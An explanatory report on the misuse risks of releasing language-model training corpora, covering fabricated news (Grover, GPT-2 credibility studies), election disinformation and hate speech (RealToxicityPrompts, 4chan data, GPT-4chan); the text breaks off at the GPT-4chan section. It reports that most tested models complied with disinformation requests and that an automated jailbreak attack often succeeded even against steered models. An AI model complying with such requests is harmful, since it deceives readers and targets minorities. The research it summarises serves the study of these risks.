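# Misuse risks of releasing text corpora that can train language models: hate speech, fabricated news and release practices

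## What a pretraining corpus is and why its release raises a misuse question

A pretraining corpus is a very large body of text from which a language model learns to write. Research groups publish such corpora so that other people can inspect them and train models on them, and some of these groups now warn that people could misuse the corpora. Aralikatte, Cheng and colleagues (2023) presented *Vārta*, a corpus of 41.8 million news articles in English and 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. In their ethics statement, they concede that the corpus could help someone build models that "generate hate speech, fake news, etc."

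The researchers originally wanted to train models to write headlines, so they crawled DailyHunt, an Indian news aggregator that carries articles from more than 1,700 publishers. They collected about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then realized that their dataset matched existing pretraining corpora for Indic languages in size. They warn about misuse because a corpus large enough to train a text generator can also train one that writes hateful or false text.

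Dahir, an independent researcher, released 819,322 Somali web documents. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), Dahir described them as usable for surveillance or disinformation and added, "We cannot prevent such use."

Sources use the terms hate speech, fabricated news and disinformation loosely. In this report, hate speech is text that attacks or degrades people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, caste or ethnic minority. Fabricated news, which many papers call fake news, is false text in the form of a news article, meant to deceive. Disinformation is the broader term for any falsehood that someone spreads on purpose.

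Both warnings are inferences from what a corpus is for. Aralikatte and colleagues did not train a hate speech generator to see how well it worked, and Dahir trained no language model at all. Judging the warnings requires some knowledge of how a collection of text is turned into a program that writes.

### What the text is and where it comes from

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the web, including news sites, blogs, forums and encyclopedias. Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away, supplies the raw material for many corpora. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several European universities, lists C4, ROOTS and FineWeb among the web archives that public research has mainly relied on since GPT-3, and names Dolma and the Pile as corpora that add books and educational material. Corpora can also be built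 from older print. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly from scanned periodicals.

Corpus builders spend most of their effort cleaning raw web text. Dahir began with 1,372,052 documents from two public web collections and the Somali Wikipedia. The pipeline removed exact duplicates, repaired garbled characters, dropped documents that were under 50 words or not in Somali, and removed near-duplicates. Finally, it scored each document by how many of its five-character strings also occur in good Somali Wikipedia articles, and discarded the lowest-scoring 15%. About 60% of the original documents remained.

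All of these steps check only the form of a text, so a fluent tirade against a minority would pass them. Dahir applied no content filter and tells users to apply their own.

### How training makes a text generator

A language model consists of parameters, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. In next-token training the model works through the corpus from left to right, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the training program calculates the average loss:

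L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. A higher probability means a smaller loss. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower L, and repeats this until it has gone through the whole corpus, sometimes more than once.

If the corpus contains the sentence "The minister opened the new bridge," a model early in training might give "bridge" a probability of 0.05 after "The minister opened the new", which adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.20, the contribution falls to about 1.6. The formula doesn't measure truth or decency, so a model lowers its loss just as well by predicting a lie or a slur in the corpus. To generate text, the program starts with an opening supplied by the user, picks a next token according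 to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Aralikatte and colleagues used a variant in which they hid short spans and whole sentences from a model called Vārta-T5 and trained it to fill them in. After further training on headlines, it scored 40.48 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output's wording follows the human headline. mT5, a multilingual model that had learned from web text in 101 languages, scored 36.88 after the same further training. So a model trained on the corpus can write short news text competently, which is the part of the ethics statement that the paper supports with evidence.

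A corpus's size limits how capable a model it can train on its own. Kocur uses a common rule of thumb that training makes the best use of computing time at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Vārta supports a model of roughly 450 million parameters. SomaliWeb holds about 303 million words, which Dahir's tokenizer would split into some 470 million tokens, enough for a model of about 23 million parameters. The rule doesn't cap model size, but a model that small, trained on nothing else, would write poorly. Someone who wanted Somali disinformation would more plausibly use the corpus to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text.

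### Releasing text and releasing weights

Publishing a trained model's parameters, or weights, gives anyone with suitable hardware a working text generator that they can run the same day. Someone who downloads a corpus must still train a model on it, which takes code, computing time and some skill. But they control everything about that model, including whether it goes through the later training that companies use to teach their models to refuse harmful requests.

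Training a language model can be cheap. Kocur trained three models from scratch for about $104, the largest with 349 million parameters, and published the corpus, code and weights together. The release includes a warning that the models reproduce the prejudices of their period, "including antisemitic statements," which did not require anyone to intend that result. But a small model that continues Polish prose in the spelling of 1890 is of little use to a modern propagandist, and the $104 is a poor guide to what a useful one would cost.

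How much work remains after pretraining depends on the corpus. A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given. *It's All Training* reports that two 600-million-parameter models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until they had a second round of training. The paper's own corpus, SYNTH, already contains questions, instructions and answers. Other language models wrote its almost 80 billion tokens of text from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model trained on SYNTH follows instructions straight away, which saves work for any user, including one who intends misuse.

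### When a technology counts as dual use

A released corpus can be dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. SomaliWeb shows one benefit. Somali has around 25 million speakers, but Dahir argues that before SomaliWeb, nobody could check what "Somali training data" meant in any given model because there was no documented corpus to compare it with.

Nearly everything meets a definition this broad. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though it would be strange to blame the manufacturer. They suggest a narrower criterion, "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malevolent or negligent use, and draw a comparison with biological weapons. Armies had long poisoned wells or handed out infected blankets, but rarely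 and with local effect. Specific concern about biological weapons arose only when research on anthrax, typhoid and botulinum showed the harm they could do at scale.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) instead defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of something developed without harmful intent. This excludes careless use and unintended harms, such as a translation system that gets women's professions wrong. A publisher who negligently publishes large amounts of unchecked machine-written news could meet Grinbaum and Adomaitis's criterion but would not meet this one.

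Vārta's ethics statement easily meets the broad definition. The narrow one is harder to meet because it requires evidence that a generator built from the corpus could do large-scale harm and that the corpus contributed to that harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis hold that research on powerful language models qualifies under the narrow definition, partly because such models can make disinformation cheaper and more effective. A corpus can contribute to such harm only after someone trains a model on it, so their argument about models does not automatically apply to corpora.

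### The question on the conference form

Authors must now address misuse risks when they submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist on research practice and ethics, and it rejects papers submitted without the checklist before review. In item 11, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse," with pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets given as examples. NeurIPS also tells researchers in its code of ethics to disclose whether others could use their work to promote hate speech or influence political processes.

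The NeurIPS guidance offers little help to the maker of a text corpus. The safeguards it lists, which are usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters, are all for models. Its only advice on scraped datasets is that authors should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images, which doesn't help someone releasing news articles. The question in the 2026 guidelines on the NeurIPS website covers only models. Authors may answer yes, no or not applicable, and a no is generally not grounds for rejection. The conference publishes the answers with the final paper, so the main pressure on authors is that readers will see them.

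The SYNTH team answered "not applicable," which the form defines as meaning that the paper poses no such risks. In its justification, however, the team claims only "limited dual-use risk." Its two main reasons are that the models are small, with at most 1.05 billion parameters active at a time, and that the corpus derives from openly licensed encyclopedic sources rather than a web scrape. It adds that an outside annotation model rated the corpus near the top for safety. The argument about sources is a good one for hateful content, since text derived from Wikipedia articles should contain little of it. The argument about the size of the team's own models is weaker, because anyone who downloads SYNTH can train a larger one or mix in other text.

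Other authors have given much the same reasons but ticked a different box. *LittleLearner* (2026) introduces a small model and a corpus restricted to what American children learn up to fifth grade, and answers yes, citing the filtered content and the model's size. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) also answers yes, but because the licences of the original data led the authors not to release their training data, which is a reason about copyright rather than misuse. Aralikatte and colleagues published links instead of articles because their sources restrict redistribution, but did not present this as a protection against hate speech. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) answers yes and refers to documentation that describes acceptable uses. Four papers are too few to represent the field, but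 they show that a yes can refer to filtering, a licence restriction or documentation.

Language technology conferences have a similar form. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the Association for Computational Linguistics, asks authors whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, citing disinformation as an example and listing dual use as a point to consider. Since EMNLP 2025, the association has also published the answers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced.

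### What researchers do about dual use

Kaffee and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of language researchers from April to June 2022. It had 23 questions and was advertised on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished. Of those 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% said they thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse, and some limited access to what they had made. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

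Respondents also rated how vulnerable the tasks in their own area were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8. "Resources and Evaluation," the area that includes dataset creation, averaged 3.1, with manipulation among the harms named. Some averages rest on as few as three answers, so the gap may mean little, though it would fit the idea that people who build corpora feel further from the harm than people who build generators.

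People who care about dual use are probably more likely to finish a survey on it, so the true share who take no precautions may well be higher. The answers also predate ChatGPT. Almost all the respondents worked in Europe and North America, with three in Asia and one in Africa, so the survey provides almost no evidence about researchers in the places where people speak the languages of Vārta and SomaliWeb.

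Respondents who could say when they considered misuse did so mostly while developing ideas and writing the paper, and less after submitting it. This matters particularly for corpora, because strangers begin to download them at about that stage.

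## How a corpus of real news can produce fabricated news

Vārta consists of articles from established Indian publishers, but its ethics statement says that a model trained on it could produce fake news. A language model trained on journalism learns the form of a news report, and a user can then supply a false claim for it to write up in that form.

A report of a bridge collapse usually opens with the place, the day and the number of casualties. It quotes an official by name and title, adds a sentence on the bridge's history and keeps a neutral tone. Next-token training teaches a model to reproduce these conventions, which are the same whether or not the bridge fell. A model trained on thousands of accurate reports can therefore write one about a collapse that never happened, once a user names the bridge. Carefully edited articles are more useful for this purpose than crude hoaxes, because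 they follow the conventions consistently and a model mostly learns to write the kind of text it was trained on.

### RealNews and Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built such a generator, Grover, to study the threat before anyone used one at scale. They knew of no large corpus of news articles with headlines, dates and bylines, so they made one, called RealNews. They started with web pages that Common Crawl had copied between December 2016 and March 2019 and kept those on the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed. Software then separated each article's text from its headline, authors and date. After they removed duplicates, 120 gigabytes of text remained. The largest version of Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI had announced in February 2019.

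An ordinary language model treats a document as a single run of text, so a user can steer it only by writing the opening. Grover treats an article as five fields and models their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, such as nytimes.com, and works as a label for its house style. A joint probability covers every combination of the five fields, so it also determines how likely any one field is, given the others. If a user fixes the domain, date and headline, Grover draws the article from

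p(body | domain, date, headline)

where the bar means "given." The tokens still come one at a time, but the probability of each now depends on the fixed fields as well as on the text so far. The domain steers the style, and the headline steers the subject and the claim.

Five fields can come in 120 different orders, too many for a model to learn efficiently. Zellers and colleagues therefore kept one standard order and randomly split the fields of each training article into two groups, which can be done in only 32 ways. They trained Grover to generate one group after the other, and left out fields at random so that the model could work from incomplete information.

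### The vaccine headline

In the paper's main example, Grover writes an article in the style of the *New York Times* from the headline "Link found between autism and vaccines". The claim is false, and large studies have found no such link. The article credits the finding to researchers at the University of California San Diego and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It names a journal, reports a fivefold increase in risk and quotes a lead author with medical qualifications. Near the end, it includes a note on who funded the study and a paragraph about the medical school, as a university press release would.

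The user supplied a six-word falsehood, and the model added the kinds of details that real science reporting uses to show where a claim comes from, though it could not check any of them. Further down, the generated text contradicts the user's claim when a supposed co-author says that early vaccination should reduce the risk of autism by 33 percent.

In another anti-vaccine example, Zellers and colleagues gave Grover a domain, date and headline, and it generated the article. It then generated a matching byline, and finally a new headline that suited the text better than the one they had provided. They also gave it the *New York Times* domain, a date and the name of the columnist Paul Krugman, and it generated a headline and an opinion piece about impeaching Donald Trump.

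### What training on news added

Zellers and colleagues measured how well Grover predicted real articles from April 2019, the month after its training data ended. They reported perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss L from the previous section:

perplexity = exp(L)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. The largest Grover model reached a perplexity of 8.7 (an average loss of about 2.16) when given the domain, date, authors and headline. Those fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

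The choice of corpus made a much larger difference. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that includes news and much else. The two smaller Grover models had the same architecture and number of parameters as the two smaller GPT-2 models, but had a perplexity more than 5 points lower on the April articles. Zellers and colleagues suggest that the non-news text in WebText may explain the gap.

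This is good evidence that training on a news corpus makes a model better at predicting news. But the test favoured Grover, since the April articles were the same kind of text as its training data. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether anyone finds the output convincing. Zellers and colleagues asked readers to rate only Grover's articles, so they have no evidence that readers would have trusted GPT-2's less.

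### How readers rated Grover's articles

Zellers and colleagues used four sets of 100 articles for the reader test. Two sets were written by people, one from mainstream outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian* and the other from sites the paper classes as propaganda, including Infowars and Natural News. The largest Grover model generated the other two sets, one from the metadata of mainstream articles and one from the metadata of propaganda. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness.

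Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored lower for trustworthiness than the real articles, but its propaganda scored higher than propaganda written by humans, with an average of 2.42 compared with 2.19. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper calls this rewriting, but Grover generated a new article from the metadata and then a new headline, without editing the original text.

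One pair of articles shows how tone can produce such a gain. A Natural News piece against adding fluoride to drinking water is full of rhetorical questions and breaks off to advertise a colloidal silver mouthwash. Raters gave it 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, written from the same headline but in the style of the *Huffington Post*, scored 2.7. It attributes its claims to the US Geological Survey and to doctors at Harvard and Duke, and concedes that most studies have found nothing alarming. It also warns about "the fluoride vaccine," which does not exist, but the raters evidently gave more weight to the article's sober tone.

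The raters were asked whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. A 2 meant that something seemed "a bit fishy" and a 3 that the article could come from a source the rater would trust, so the average rose by about a quarter of the gap between the two. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this question emphasizes style. A reader might find an article professionally written and still reject what it says. The study did not ask whether the raters believed the claim, remembered it later or would have passed it on.

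The reviewer who summarized the assessment of the paper for NeurIPS in 2019 raised a related objection, that the paper risked confusing "fake text," which a computer generates, with "fake news," which is untrue whoever writes it. For example, a computer-generated summary of a basketball game can be entirely accurate.

Raters also found that Grover's articles matched their headlines less well than the human propaganda did, scoring them 2.64 out of 3 against 2.85. A propagandist using Grover in 2019 therefore got a more respectable tone but less control over the message.

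### The Cornell study of GPT-2

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain used early access from OpenAI to test whether readers found GPT-2's news credible. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of how it released the model, reports the results. In an early survey, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable continuations. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically similar to that for the real article.

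Picking the best outputs makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up in which no person selected the stories. Each of the three versions generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the smallest version, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest.

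Some readers trusted the stories for qualities typical of edited journalism. One said a story "wasn't sensationalist," another that it "seemed to lack any overt bias," and a third pointed to "specifics and quotes." Some readers caught errors, such as an account of two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many who noticed inaccuracies explained them away and rated the story on its general plausibility. Several suspected fake news, but nobody said that the author might not be human.

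In the published version of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that the generated stories, though credible to readers, did little to change their views on foreign policy. Partisanship also affected how credible readers found a story.

GPT-2 learned from general web text, without a corpus like RealNews, and readers still found much of its news credible. Even in 2019, then, producing plausible news did not require a dedicated news corpus. The Cornell surveys and the Grover test used different questions and scales, so their scores cannot be used to judge which model was more convincing.

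### Readers and newer models

General-purpose models have since made Grover obsolete for writing fabricated news. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared 13 general-purpose models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model released in April 2024. The models produced false content about British elections, including news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies. In experiments, 2,340 people tried to tell this content from human writing. For almost all the models released since 2022, participants failed to recognize the content as machine-written more than half the time. Content from two of the models passed as human more often than content written by people.

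Most of the models also complied with requests for election disinformation without special tricks. The few that refused tended to refuse harmless election questions too. Williams and colleagues ran several of the models in a compressed form that needs less memory, as someone working on their own computer might. All 13 models are more than two years old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

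Small models may be enough to write news that passes as human. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge whether short news texts came from a person or a machine. On a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human), texts from each of six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves little human writing for comparison. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, with 2,318 judgments, or about two per person, but a stated minimum of five texts each. The finding agrees with that of Williams and colleagues, whose experiments are stronger evidence.

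Newer models also seem to have overcome Grover's tendency to drift from its headline. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* (2026), an experiment with journalism students in China and Vietnam, AI-written articles had their largest advantage over human-written ones in how well they matched their headlines, scoring 5.60 against 5.00. The students saw no significant difference in factual accuracy or use of sources, but they rated only how accurate the articles seemed, which is all an ordinary reader can judge without checking.

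Readers are somewhat better at spotting falsehood than at spotting machine authorship. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed headlines about Russia's war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Participants rated how real the headlines seemed on a four-point scale, giving false ones an average of 2.15 and true ones 2.60. Ratings hardly differed between human-written headlines (2.34) and machine-written ones (2.40). Still, participants rated 34% of the false headlines as mostly or completely real.

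Stefkovics and Gere also asked about sharing, which the Grover test did not cover. Participants were willing to share 26% of the false headlines and 34% of the true ones, and whether a machine wrote the headline again made almost no difference. These answers are only a rough guide to what people share on social media, where algorithms and friends influence what spreads.

Studies of longer texts are less reassuring. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), participants rated fake articles about South Africa slightly more credible than true ones, at 3.37 against 3.27 out of 5. For *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025), 110 participants in a university competition used language models to write 252 fake stories. Human judges identified fake stories with about 60% accuracy, and language models did no better.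 These results may be consistent with the European ones. A headline about a well-known war makes a bare claim that readers can compare with what they already know, while a full article on a less familiar subject gives them quotations, context and a confident tone.

Telling readers that a machine wrote an article might not make them more suspicious, even if a propagandist could be made to disclose it. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a review of 47 studies, found that in most of the studies with usable results on credibility, naming AI as the author had either no effect or an effect that varied with the circumstances.

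*Generative propaganda* (2025) studied a state-backed disinformation site before and after it adopted AI tools, and found that the tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of topics. Publishing many more articles can benefit a propaganda operation even if they are no more persuasive than before.

### Removing bad articles from a news corpus

Removing false or disreputable articles from a corpus before release may not prevent its use for fabricating news. Nobody can fact-check 41.8 million articles by hand, so in practice a publisher has to filter by source. RealNews was already limited to outlets indexed by Google News, yet the best-known fake news generator of its time was trained on it.

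That filter was loose, however. Zellers and colleagues did not say whether the propaganda sites in their reader test were among the 5,000 domains, and they did not train a second Grover on reputable outlets alone, so their results can't show how much difference a stricter filter would have made. But there is little reason to expect that it would have offered much protection, because Grover took the false claim from the user's headline and learned the style of a real news report from the corpus. The fluoride article gained trust by sounding less like Natural News and more like a mainstream outlet. Removing disreputable sources from a corpus would increase the proportion of writing that readers trust, which could make deliberate fabrications more convincing.

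Removing false articles can still help people who use a model honestly, because a model trained on fewer hoaxes is less likely to repeat one when nobody asked for it. The ethics statement for Vārta, however, is about people who want a false story and already know what it should say.

Publishers of a corpus could remove metadata such as domains and bylines, which would make it harder for a model trained only on that corpus to imitate a particular newspaper or columnist on request. But Grover needed those labels because it could not follow instructions, whereas a modern general-purpose model can take a plain-language description of the desired outlet, subject and tone. Headlines also carry a risk, because pairs of headlines and articles can train a model to write an article for a given headline. Removing them would do more damage to legitimate work, however, since headline-writing models like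 those trained on Vārta learn from the same pairs.

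## How hateful text in a corpus becomes generated hate speech

A language model can draw the content of hate speech from its training text, whereas a user who wants fabricated news has to supply the falsehood. A model trained on thousands of posts abusing a minority learns their slurs, stereotypes and conspiracy theories along with their sentence patterns, and it can reproduce that abuse for a user who did not ask for it.

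Hateful text can reach a model during pretraining because most web corpora contain a small share of it. Someone can also collect mostly hateful text and fine-tune an existing model on it.

### Hateful text in a general web corpus

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested how readily language models of the time produced toxic text. It counted a text as toxic if Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, gave it at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The paper's figures therefore include plain swearing and insults, and may miss hatred in polite language.

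RealToxicityPrompts took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's WebText, drawing 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale to get enough toxic examples. It cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which left about 77,000 prompts that were not toxic themselves. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL then continued each prompt 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time.

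With 25 attempts per prompt, 48% of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation from GPT-2, 50% from GPT-3 and 60% from GPT-1. For toxic prompts, the share ranged from 82% to 90%.

The number of attempts matters for reading these results. If every continuation has the same probability p of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

This reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.027, or one continuation in 37. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average must be somewhat higher. A person who tried a harmless prompt once would usually get a harmless answer, but a service generating millions of texts a day would constantly produce toxic ones.

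Gehman and colleagues also scored the training text. They found that 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText were toxic. In OpenAI's own WebText, 4.3% were toxic, or roughly 340,000 of about 8 million documents, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 WebText documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

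Finding toxic text in both a corpus and a model's output does not prove that one caused the other. As evidence of a connection, Gehman and colleagues point out that CTRL produced much less toxic text without a prompt when set to write like Wikipedia. When given harmless prompts, the same setting still produced toxic text at least once for 44% of them. By their own account, this setting is a label that makes the general CTRL model write in an encyclopedic style. The 44% figure therefore does not show that even a very clean corpus offers little protection, although they also describe the model as trained only on Wikipedia, which would support that conclusion.

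*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its method estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to a model's toxicity, then suppresses the influence of the tokens that contribute most during training. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than models trained without this step.

The classifier is a weak point in all of this research. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs, and their judgments matched Perspective's on 80% of them. Such classifiers also tend to give high toxicity scores to African American English and to harmless statements that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man." Google has changed Perspective since 2020, so *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) rescored every method it compared instead of relying on older figures. The basic finding has held up, though. *GLaM* (2021),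 which introduced a much larger model, also found that harmless prompts were very likely to produce some toxic continuation. The 2026 paper still tests pretrained models without safety training because they are more likely to produce toxic text in response to provocative prompts.

### Adding 4chan text to a pretraining corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of toxic text directly. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters, from scratch on C4, a filtered web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, raising the proportion from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain any difference. The mixtures contained 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

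They exaggerate by treating the 4chan posts as almost completely toxic. The posts came from a corpus that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had collected from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Perspective scored only 37% of the posts above 0.5 for toxicity, so a corpus with 10% 4chan text contains far less than 10% toxic text by that measure.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups. Without any countermeasure, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%.

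The order reversed once the researchers tried to reduce the toxicity. They compared three methods: an instruction to be respectful; DPO, which is further training that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others; and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal state while it writes. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, for the model trained without 4chan text and the one trained with 10%. The last column gives average loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

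| Countermeasure | ToxiGen: 0% / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% / 10% 4chan | Loss: 0% / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
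| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

After every countermeasure, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so its results are less impressive than they look. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is better evidence, since toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with almost no extra loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good answers produced only a small advantage.

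Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since it may differ for larger models.

### Why toxic text made toxicity easier to control

While a model processes text, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in that space, so that moving the state along the direction makes the concept more or less present. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, and some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

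Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vectors of length 1. The value is 0 if concept i overlaps with no other concept and 1 if another concept lies along the same line.

Steering moves the model's state a distance α away from the toxicity direction. This also shifts every other concept by α times its overlap with toxicity. If the overlap is 0.8, an unrelated concept moves 80% as far as toxicity does, and the model loses some ability to write about it. A smaller overlap, such as 0.2, lets a developer steer harder before the text gets worse.

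Li and colleagues suggest that clean training text contains too little toxicity for a model to learn a distinct direction for it. They first tested this on a tiny model that had to learn 12 patterns using four dimensions. When they made one group of patterns rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the others, and the entanglement fell as they added examples back.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each of the 384 attention heads in the Olmo models, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Each classifier had to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only that head's activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. This average gain is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with especially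 high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the 30 best heads.

This result applies to developers who want a harmless model and control how people use it. Someone who has the weights can leave out the steering and have the more toxic of the two models. Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it still succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time, respectively.

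Other research gives reason to doubt that bad text is generally useful in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the amount of pretraining text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The effects persisted through later safety training, and models given more positive examples ended up better behaved than those given safety training alone. The paper didn't study hate speech, so the two findings may both be right, but a developer can't assume that later training will undo the effects of a corpus.

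### Concentrating the toxic text

Gehman and colleagues also tested the other route, fine-tuning, in a small experiment. Using about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, they trained one version of GPT-2 further on toxic documents and another on non-toxic ones.

Without a prompt, the original GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. Further training on the toxic documents raised this to 93%, while training on the non-toxic ones lowered it to 9%. With harmless prompts, the chance was 48% for the original model, 77% after training on the toxic documents and 23% after training on the non-toxic ones.

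The additional text amounted to less than 2% of OpenWebText by number of documents. So toxic text that would make up a small part of a web corpus can dominate a model's behaviour when someone selects it and trains the model on it last. Releasing a ready-made collection of hateful text is therefore different from releasing a web corpus that contains some.

### The /pol/ corpus

Papasavva and colleagues released such a collection in January 2020, with 134.5 million posts from more than 3.3 million threads on /pol/, written between June 2016 and November 2019. 4chan deletes threads within days after they become inactive, so the researchers' software checked the board every five minutes and saved each thread when it closed. Much of the text would otherwise no longer be publicly available.

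The 4chan corpus was meant to help researchers train hate speech classifiers, follow how falsehoods spread from 4chan to other sites, and study reactions to events such as elections. To support this work, its posts were labelled with Perspective scores and the people and places they mentioned. Anyone could download the corpus for free, whereas earlier research groups had mostly shared their 4chan data on request or not at all.

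The paper warns readers that the content is "highly toxic, racist, and hateful." Its ethics paragraph covers the posters' anonymity and 4chan's terms of service. It does not consider that someone might train a text generator on the posts, although GPT-2 had been public for almost a year.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned a model he called GPT-4chan. He started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. His Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, posted as ykilcher42, links to the published dataset.

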